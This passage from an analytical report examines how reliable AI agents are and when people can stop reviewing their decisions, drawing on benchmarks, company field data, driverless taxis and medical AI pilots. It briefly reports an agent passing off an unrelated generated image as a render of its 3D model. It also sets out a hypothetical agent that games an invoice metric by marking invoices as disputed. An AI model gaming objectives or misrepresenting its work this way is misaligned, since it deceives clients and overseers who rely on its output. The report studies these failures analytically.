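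All this assumes that long tasks are chains of short ones. Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* suggests a different explanation, in which a task's length works like a chess player's rating. A longer task is a stronger opponent, and the agent beats it with a probability that depends on the gap between them. In the simplest version,

P(success) = h / (h + t)

This puts the 80% horizon at a quarter of the 50% horizon without assuming a chain of steps, and METR measured almost exactly that ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

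Whether another attempt helps depends on why the agent failed. Trying again or adding a checker will often fix a failure caused by bad luck at one of many easy steps, but more attempts won't help much if one part of the task is beyond the agent.

METR's repeated runs suggest that every step was within reach in some failed tasks, but not in many others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded about half the time. It succeeded in all six runs on about a third of the tasks, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance of success on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64.

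*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the mixture of tasks also undermines Ord's second conclusion. Suppose that on half of all tasks, an agent's chance of success halves with every hour of length, and on the other half it halves with every ten hours. The average success rate drops by 28% over the first hour but by only 7% between the ninth and the tenth. The failure rate seems to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant on every task, because by ten hours nearly all the remaining successes come from the easier tasks.

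Zhao therefore compared repeated runs of the same task. If two runs agree more often than chance would predict, tasks of the same length must differ in difficulty. After allowing for these differences, Zhao found no convincing evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For several leading models, the estimates suggested a rising rate, as expected if errors lead to more errors. But the rise disappears in the newer data when the analysis includes only tasks with measured human times, and it could also mean that difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time people need.

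The time a task takes a human is an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI models. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for the models, but that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. To settle whether agents get worse as a task goes on, researchers would have to cut the same task off at several points and run each version many times.

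### A million steps without an error

When the failures are slips, engineering can help a lot. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025), an LLM-based system called MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A system with 99.9% accuracy per move would have practically no chance of finishing without an error.

MAKER avoided that in three ways:

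- Each call to the model asked for one move. The model received the current position and a method for choosing the move, but no long history in which errors could pile up.
- Several independent calls voted on each move, and the software accepted a move once it was three votes ahead of any other.
- The software threw out answers that were overlong or in the wrong format, because those often came from a confused model.

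If each vote is right with probability p and the wrong votes all go to the same alternative, the chance that the correct move wins by k votes is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives about a 99.9% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. With p = 0.99 and the same k, the chance is only about 34%, so voting works best on a model that is already very reliable at single steps.

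MAKER made no errors. Most moves needed only the first few votes, which kept the cost manageable, but a few took many more rounds than independent errors would explain. On those moves the model was probably repeating the same mistake, a problem the third measure was meant to reduce. The voting and the supplied method were probably important, because smaller requests alone had not been enough for Gemini 2.5 Pro in Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' experiment.

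The result shows that an LLM's slips don't have to limit how long a task it can complete. It is weaker evidence about ordinary jobs, because the Tower of Hanoi has a known method that divides the work into equal steps, each with one right move. If ten copies of a model reply to an unhappy customer, they write ten different replies, and several may be fine, so there are no matching answers to count. The full position of the disks also fits in a line or two, while a bookkeeper may need to know about a phone call from last month.

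Voting also doesn't help when every copy of the model makes the same mistake. If one copy takes a fraudster's email as genuine, the others probably will too, and they will all approve the payment.

The difficulty is greatest for open-ended work, where no one can say in advance what the steps are. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that depend more on judgement. In one of them, models had to design new tests for AI systems. METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). To divide such a task into smaller steps, somebody has to know what a good design looks like, and the models got that part wrong.

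The tasks AI systems can reliably complete in real offices are also much shorter than the benchmark suggests. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that the 80% horizons for work inside OpenAI and Google are 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's data. These ratios are rough because the companies' tasks and scoring differ from METR's. But METR also says that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

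### What a reliable agent would look like

A supervisor needs to know which tasks an agent fails as well as how often it fails. Suppose two agents each process half of all invoices correctly. One gets every British supplier's invoice right and every foreign supplier's wrong, while the other has a 50% chance of getting any given invoice right. A company can give the first agent all its British invoices and have people handle the rest, but it can't do much with the second because it can't predict which invoices that agent will get wrong.

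*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes measures that separate cases like these. To measure consistency, researchers run each task several times, calculate the task's success rate p, and average (2p − 1)² over all tasks. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0. An agent that fails every time also scores 1, so a high consistency score means little without accuracy. To measure robustness, researchers make some of the agent's tools fail and divide its new success rate by its normal one. An agent that drops from 80% to 60% scores 0.75.

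Predictability may matter most to someone deciding whether to stop checking an agent's work. It measures how well the agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures. Suppose an agent gets 50 of 1,000 invoices wrong, and 45 of those errors are among the 100 invoices it is least sure about. If a clerk checks only those 100 and corrects the errors, 5 remain, and the clerk has skipped 900 invoices. Predictability has greatly reduced the supervision the agent needs without making it more accurate.

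*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) observes that most agent failures do little harm but a few are catastrophic, and recommends examining everything an agent does instead of only the final result. An agent that deletes a customer database and restores it from a backup may still submit a perfect report. For agents that act on the outside world, the review also recommends measuring recoverability.

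Known engineering methods can already make AI systems much more reliable, without an algorithmic breakthrough, when the work divides into steps with checkable answers. Paying invoices is mostly work of this kind, because software can compare the amount with the order, block duplicate payments and hold any payment that goes to a new bank account. These methods help much less where nobody can define a correct step, or where the model's judgement is too poor to recognise a mistake. In those cases, the remaining obstacle may well be reasoning.

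A company also needs evidence that the agent is reliable. To be 95% confident that its error rate is below one in 1,000, somebody has to check about 3,000 cases in a row and find no errors (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%), and future cases have to resemble those. A firm that receives 1,000 invoices a week can collect that evidence in three weeks, but it could never do so for a task that comes up twice a year, such as negotiating a merger.

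## What do people supervising AI agents still contribute?

Better reasoning would mainly relieve supervisors of catching errors, one of the five jobs described in the first section, so its effect on their workload depends on how much time that job takes. The most detailed figures come from Anthropic and OpenAI, which both studied their own products, used AI for much of the classifying, and have a commercial interest in the results.

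### From approving to watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses data from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and from its public API, which other companies' software uses to run Claude. Anthropic can follow a Claude Code session from start to finish. In the API data, it sees single actions, such as running a piece of code or sending an email, but can't tell which ones belong to the same job. For privacy reasons, Claude read and classified the records.

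Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so people weren't simply letting more mistakes through. The models improved in those months, and the staff probably also got better at using them.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Interrupting is the only way to step in for users who just watch, and users who approve every action have little need to do it. Many users moved from approving each action (being "in the loop") to watching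 and interrupting when needed (being "on the loop"). Some of the difference may also arise because people who found Claude unreliable gave up long before their 750th session.

These changes don't closely follow improvements in the models. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. That growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that its models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them.

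On Anthropic's API, a person seemed to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. This is the opposite of what we would expect if people stayed involved mainly because models can't reason through hard problems. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many, and that complex tasks may come from more experienced users. The figure across all tasks was 73%, which is probably too high because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. However, a customer's staff may also review work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

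### Why the work stops

Anthropic also had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The table lists the most common reasons. Its last column is an interpretation and not part of Anthropic's data.

| Who stopped the work | Reason | Share | What might remove the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | More context or better reasoning |
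| Person | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% | Better software, or better judgement about when to stop |
| Person | Had enough help to continue alone | 7% | Nothing needs fixing |
| Person | Wanted to do the next step, such as testing | 7% | Better checking, in some cases |
| Person | Changed the requirements | 5% | Nothing, since the goal changed |
| Claude | To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | Knowing what the user prefers, or better reasoning |
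| Claude | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Access to the tests and logs |
| Claude | To clarify a vague request | 13% | More context |
| Claude | To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| Claude | To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission in advance |

The largest category of reasons people interrupt Claude is also the hardest to interpret, because Anthropic counts supplying facts and correcting mistakes together. For example, it includes both a user telling Claude that the company moved to another database last week and a user pointing out that Claude's code divides by the wrong total. Faulty reasoning could therefore explain almost none of these interruptions or almost all of them. The listed human reasons also add up to only 68%, and the figures leave out corrections that people make after Claude has finished a turn.

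When Claude stops on its own, 23% of the time it is to ask for credentials or approval, which better reasoning would not supply. Claude also stops to offer the user a choice of approaches. A better model might see that one approach is clearly best and not need to ask, but it can't deduce whether the user would rather have the work done cheaply or quickly.

Agents that reason better may ask their supervisors more questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude can tell, to some extent, when it is uncertain, but cautions that it may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments.

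### People mostly decide what to do

Anthropic's later study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude listed the important decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to itself. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan, such as what code to write.

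Knowing the subject helped a great deal, and being a programmer mattered less. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices in the subject had verified successes in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above, after adjusting for the kind and value of the work. In sessions that produced code, the rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for everyone else.

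One of Anthropic's examples of an expert is an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but can tell Claude exactly which rules a script for reconciling accounts must enforce. The accountant also notices when the script mishandles an unusual case at the end of the month. The rules are context, which a company could write down once for every future session. Noticing the unusual case is catching an error, which a better model might do itself. The data don't show which helped more. Claude also rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected it or it corrected the user, so the rating isn't independent of how well the session went.

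OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar division of labour between its research staff and their agents. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work, but high-level planning made up only a "minimal fraction" of the text they produced. OpenAI says people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. The amount of text is a poor measure of the agents' ability to plan, because a plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out, and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves.

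OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours. Whatever their success rate, the agents therefore finished fewer than half of the tasks of that length without intervention. These figures leave out tasks whose outcome was unclear. OpenAI doesn't give the reasons for the interventions, and some may have been unnecessary. It says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which works under human direction, and aims for an automated researcher by March 2028.

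Agents now supply some of the context that people used to provide. OpenAI staff report that agents are very good at troubleshooting the company's research software. Attendance has fallen at the office hours that several teams held to help researchers with experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This evidence is partly anecdotal, but it suggests that an agent with access to the right files can find information that people previously had to ask each other for.

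Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February 2026. The figure comes from the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which rates work from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). "Leads" means AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. At AL3, Claude does large parts of a task under close human direction. None of the work reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AI at that level would have to identify a problem, work out what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy the solution on its own.

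A project could therefore count as led by Claude even if a person chose it, described it and supervised it throughout. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

Outside reviewers have previously found problems with a company's assessment of its own automation. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied partly on a staff survey about using the models, and found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's objections included the sample size and the framing of the questions. The index is a different measure, but it would also benefit from an outside check. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over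 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators see internal data much as its employees do.

### What happens when nobody steers

Field data can't show what the agents would have produced if people hadn't stepped in. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by giving agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that LLMs adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage and computers for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

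The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing setups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished papers. People fixed a bug in the harness, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but they didn't help with the research itself. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

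The agents' main problem seems to have been how they tested ideas, rather than missing context. They could search the web, and the reviewers said that their first ideas resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets and dropped them too soon. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within about 14 hours, then argued that no such detector could work and spent the remaining days supporting that claim. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

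The agents also had plenty of criticism. They could send drafts to an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised Nguyen's objection that six failed attempts don't prove a method impossible. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have started again. They also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

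A model reviewing the paper could therefore recognise the faulty inference, but the agent writing the paper didn't act on the criticism. This was partly because the AI reviews listed serious faults alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them as equally important. A better reviewer would rank its objections, but the agent would still need to know when to abandon an idea and what to try next.

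Kirgis and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor judgement and a lack of creative problem-solving. Some of their co-authors see it as a failure of reasoning and logic, or as getting stuck on an early idea. By the practical definition used here, concluding too much from six failures is bad reasoning. Earlier trial runs of the same model with its reasoning mode off had the same faults, and their literature reviews and writing were worse. So more reasoning of the existing kind helped, but it didn't fix the main weakness.

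This is the strongest evidence in the section that people still contribute something like reasoning, but it comes from only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help. When the researchers repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, most of the problems recurred, although Sol did find a real-world dataset to work with. They couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic limits the model's ability to do this kind of research.

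### Who can tell whether the work is good?

Ordinary freelance projects need less originality than a research paper, but agents still fail at most of them. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including architectural plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. The typical project took a person 11.5 hours. An agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

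The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to that standard when the test came out in 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also ran with better software, so not all of the improvement came from the models.

Giving the agents more context would probably not fix most of these failures, because the test excludes projects that require talking to the client. Small mistakes adding up over a long project don't seem to explain them either, since success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. Among the agents tested at launch, Scale Labs found amateurish work in about 46% of failed projects, incomplete work in 36%, and corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files in 18%. Some projects had more than one fault. A simple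 program can detect a missing file or a video that stops halfway, but judging whether an animation looks professional is much harder.

In the 2026 tests, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client might, and the first agent revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results. But when it tried an AI judge in place of the human evaluators, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work, while people accepted only 6.25%. Even if the judge approved every project that people accepted, about two-thirds of the work it approved was work that people rejected.

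For example, one of GPT-5.5's clients wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't come from it. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program and look around, and current agents are still bad at using such programs. They fall short here more in operating software and seeing what is on the screen than in working through an argument.

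One person can supervise far more work when a reliable check already exists. In July 2026 a single engineer supervised the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, to the programming language Rust. The new version had to behave like the old one, and Bun's existing tests could show where it didn't, so the engineer didn't have to find every mistake by reading the code. People had done much of the checking earlier, when they wrote the tests. But tests cover only what somebody thought to test, and code that passes them may still be hard for other programmers to maintain.

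Most new code has no old version to compare it with. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. As a result, human review of the code has become the bottleneck, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. It describes this as an example of Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a whole job becomes when only part of it speeds up:

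overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/s)

Here w is the share of the total time that the sped-up part used to take, and s is how many times faster that part has become. Suppose a team used to spend 70% of its time writing code and 30% reviewing it. If agents make the writing eight times faster, the whole job becomes about 2.6 times faster. Even if the writing took no time, the job would be only about 3.3 times faster unless the team also sped up its reviews.

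## Where do AI systems already act without a person checking each decision?

Nobody reviews the individual decisions made by Waymo's driverless taxis or by an eye test for people with diabetes, so review isn't a bottleneck for them. Neither system can reason about anything outside its own narrow job, which means general reasoning isn't always necessary for a person to leave the loop. Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals is a less clear case than the headlines suggested.

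### Driverless taxis

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. The software combines data from the car's sensors with a detailed map, predicts where other road users will go, and repeatedly chooses a path. It makes these choices too quickly for a person to approve each one.

When self-driving software meets a confusing situation, remote workers give approvals or clarifications while the software remains responsible for the driving, according to the Office of Senator Markey, which investigated seven self-driving companies in 2026. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles crashes and other safety incidents, can move a stopped car remotely.

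In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. The cars were driving over four million miles a week. Waymo therefore still needs human reasoning, but only occasionally. Remote workers can also make mistakes. Every company told Senator Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff, but his office says a federal investigation of an incident with a Waymo car casts doubt on this.

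Waymo (2026) compared its record over more than 220 million driverless miles, up to the end of March 2026, with that of human drivers in the same areas. Its cars were in 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries and 82% fewer that caused any injury, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's safety page lists 47 fewer serious or fatal crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had about 50. Luck could partly explain such a small number, but even 9 crashes would have been 82% fewer than 50.

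The figures come from Waymo, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and that federal authorities also receive the crash data. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results don't apply to a snowy mountain pass. The 220 million miles driven are also too few to show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, because American roads average a little over one death per 100 million miles.

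Waymo could remove the driver because it restricts where its cars go, has measured how often they crash, and has given them a fallback for uncertain situations, usually to slow down or to stop and request help. Stopping isn't always safe, for instance in front of a fire engine, but a surgeon halfway through an operation doesn't have that option. Anyone hurt by a Waymo car also has an obvious company to claim against.

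### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system that could screen for this damage without a clinician also interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or repeating the test in a year. Its neural networks can only detect signs of this damage, such as tiny haemorrhages.

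*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the decision. The researchers recruited 900 people with diabetes and no known history of the eye disease at 10 practices. Staff with no experience of photographing eyes ran the test after a short training session. Professional photographers also took more detailed images, which specialists at a reading centre graded to set the standard for comparison.

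The researchers set the pass marks in advance. The software had to detect more than 85% of patients with more than mild disease (sensitivity) and clear more than 82.5% of the others (specificity). Among the 819 patients whose results they could analyse, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity was 90.7%.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. The software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy people, so roughly half of its referrals would be unnecessary. A test with that many errors can run without a reviewer because both kinds of error can usually be corrected later. A specialist examines everyone the software refers, and the disease tends to progress slowly, so next year's test may catch the people it missed. The authorisation also excludes people with symptoms such as persistent blurred vision, who should see a specialist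 anyway. The company behind the test, now called Digital Diagnostics, has said it accepts liability for the software's errors.

Many patients would not be tested at all without the AI test. Wolf and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial with 164 young people who had diabetes. Everyone in the group that took the AI test at their diabetes clinic completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the group that had to visit an eye specialist.

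### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's pilot is closer to the agents in earlier sections because the company Doctronic uses generative AI to question patients. When the pilot began, Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* described it as renewing prescriptions "without physician involvement". But in April 2026 the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* said a doctor was approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. A doctor was still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

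The state plans to reduce that supervision in stages. Doctors first approve each renewal before the AI issues it, then review renewals soon afterwards, and finally check random samples. The system can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only if a clinician has already prescribed them. It can't change a treatment or renew controlled drugs. It asks patients about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and passes complicated cases to a doctor.

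Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months as percentages. Out of every 1,000 requests, they work out as follows:

- The AI recommended renewing 720. The first doctor agreed on about 655 of these and wanted more information on the other 65.
- A second doctor reviewed those 65. In all but about 22 of the 720 cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.
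- The AI declined to renew the other 280. Doctors considered it too cautious in about 87 of them.

The most favourable figure, 97% approval, rests on a lenient standard because one doctor's agreement was enough, and the second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had disagreed with the AI. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, though the state has started an independent review. The doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a new symptom, they might not have noticed. The American College of Physicians objects that renewals are often more complex than they look, and that a request can be a chance to spot a worsening condition.

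Legion Health uses AI to renew some psychiatric prescriptions in Utah. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests before they can switch to reviewing its decisions afterwards, and on more than 99% of the next 1,000 before they can check only samples. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fall well short of both targets. But the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation reports that clinicians agree with Doctronic's AI as often as they agree with each other. If two doctors disagree on one case in ten, no system could match both of them 98% of the time.

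Small samples are also a problem. Even if the AI made no dangerous mistakes in 1,000 cases, its true rate of such mistakes could still be about 0.3%, or 300 dangerous renewals in every 100,000.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. An outside team that tried to misuse the system had found potential vulnerabilities, but the office thought typical users were unlikely to be harmed.

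Somebody also has to pay if a renewal injures a patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating the service, and preserves patients' right to sue. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for the AI. But the law professor Michelle Mello says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts haven't settled who is liable, mostly because nobody has brought the question to them.

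A newer Utah pilot may remove doctors from individual decisions sooner, even though its AI can start a treatment. Nolla Health's app scans a patient's face and prescribes one of eight topical acne treatments. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that doctors will approve prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients, review them weekly for the next 400, and then check at least 10% once a month. Nolla argues that this is acceptable because the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. That argument doesn't depend on the app reasoning better than Doctronic's system.

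### Does a reviewer improve the result?

A company that keeps a reviewer usually assumes that a person and an AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested that assumption by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation.

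The human-AI teams did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss came from tasks in which people chose between set options. When people created something, such as a piece of writing, the teams did slightly better than the stronger partner alone, though that gain could have been due to chance.

It mattered a great deal who was better to begin with. When the person was better, adding the AI helped (g = 0.46), and when the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both effects with AI systems of the same accuracy:

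| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. A short calculation shows why overruling gets harder as the AI improves. Suppose an AI is right with probability a, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share s of its correct answers. The final accuracy is

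a + (1 − a) × c − a × s

Suppose a reviewer corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils one in 100 of its correct answers. If the AI is 80% accurate, the reviewer raises its accuracy to about 89%. The same reviewer lowers the accuracy of a 99% accurate AI to about 98.5%, because that AI gives 99 correct answers for every error, so the reviewer has many more chances to spoil a correct answer than to fix a wrong one.

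Companies may still have reason to keep their reviewers once the AI outperforms them. The formula counts every error equally, but preventing one fatal drug interaction justifies many unnecessary phone calls. Most of the experiments also predate today's LLMs, and their results varied enormously. In over 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways to divide the work.

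Newer studies of professionals have had mixed results. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh et al., 2025) tested 92 doctors on difficult cases about how to manage patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with ordinary reference sources, but about the same as GPT-4 alone. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz et al., 2025) gave 127 law students six legal tasks. OpenAI's o1-preview improved the quality of their work on most of the tasks, but also increased the amount of invented material in it. The experiment didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show whether the students improved on the AI's work.

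Dividing cases between people and AI can work better than having a person review every answer. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report on a Swedish breast cancer screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated the risk, and a second radiologist usually read only the high-risk scans. This method detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading, and produced no more false alarms. According to an earlier report from the trial, it reduced reading work by 44%. A radiologist still read every scan, so the trial supports removing the second reader but not both.

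### When the reviewer stops checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A reviewer who has approved 500 correct renewals in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, and reading it carefully takes longer than clicking "approve".

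Qazi and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases with advice from an LLM. For half of the doctors, the advice on three of the cases included deliberate errors. Those doctors scored about 73%, compared with 85% for the others, although all 44 had taken a course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The experiment was small and the advice had a high error rate, but a lower error rate might make people even less watchful.

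Reviewers may also lose the skill they need to check an AI system's work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths called adenomas. In colonoscopies done without AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences between the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop.

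Automation bias also makes it harder to interpret the Utah results. If doctors agree with an AI 91% of the time, some of them may agree because they saw its recommendation first and didn't look much further. A better test would have doctors decide each case before they see the AI's answer.

### What does this mean for general-purpose agents?

Results from taxis and eye tests are arguably weak evidence about an agent that might both draft contracts and book flights. A taxi company can count crashes per million miles because every journey is the same kind of job. No single error rate describes the office agent, and a good record at booking flights is no evidence that its contracts are sound. Strangers can also send the agent text designed to mislead it.

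The objection is right about ability, since Waymo's safety record is no reason to let an agent run a legal department. But the claim that people must stay in the loop until machines can reason through problems also applies to narrow jobs, and the eye test is a clear counterexample. A company can also give a general-purpose model a narrow job, such as paying small invoices from known suppliers, then measure its errors and limit the damage much as the makers of the eye test did.

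People have been able to stop checking each decision without a reasoning breakthrough when the same decision comes up often enough to measure the errors, the system has a safe way to stop or hand over, and somebody accepts liability. Much professional work doesn't meet all of these conditions. A lawyer who advises a client to settle a case may never learn whether a trial would have gone better, so nobody can calculate how often such advice is wrong. The client usually can't undo the settlement, and recognising that a case is unusual enough to need a second opinion takes legal judgement. A client would need some other reason to trust a system with this work, and better reasoning could provide part of it.

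## Would better reasoning remove the need for human oversight?

Even if an AI system could solve any problem a client gave it, the client might still want a person to supervise it, because the system might not be working on the problem the client had in mind. People affected by a decision may also want to understand it and have somebody answer for it, and the law may require a person to take part. These reasons don't all call for the same amount of supervision. Someone who sets a system's aims and can stop it doesn't necessarily have to approve each output.

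### Solving the wrong problem

Developers and users can rarely specify exactly what they want, so they give a system an objective that approximates it. Suppose a company tells an agent to reduce its unpaid invoices, and judges the agent by the number still open in the accounting software. The agent can lower that number by paying the invoices, or by marking them as disputed, which closes them in the software but leaves the suppliers unpaid.

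A weak agent may never think of the second plan. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a loophole like this, and the agent considers n plans at random before choosing the one with the best score. The chance that it comes across a loophole is

P(loophole) = 1 − 0.999ⁿ

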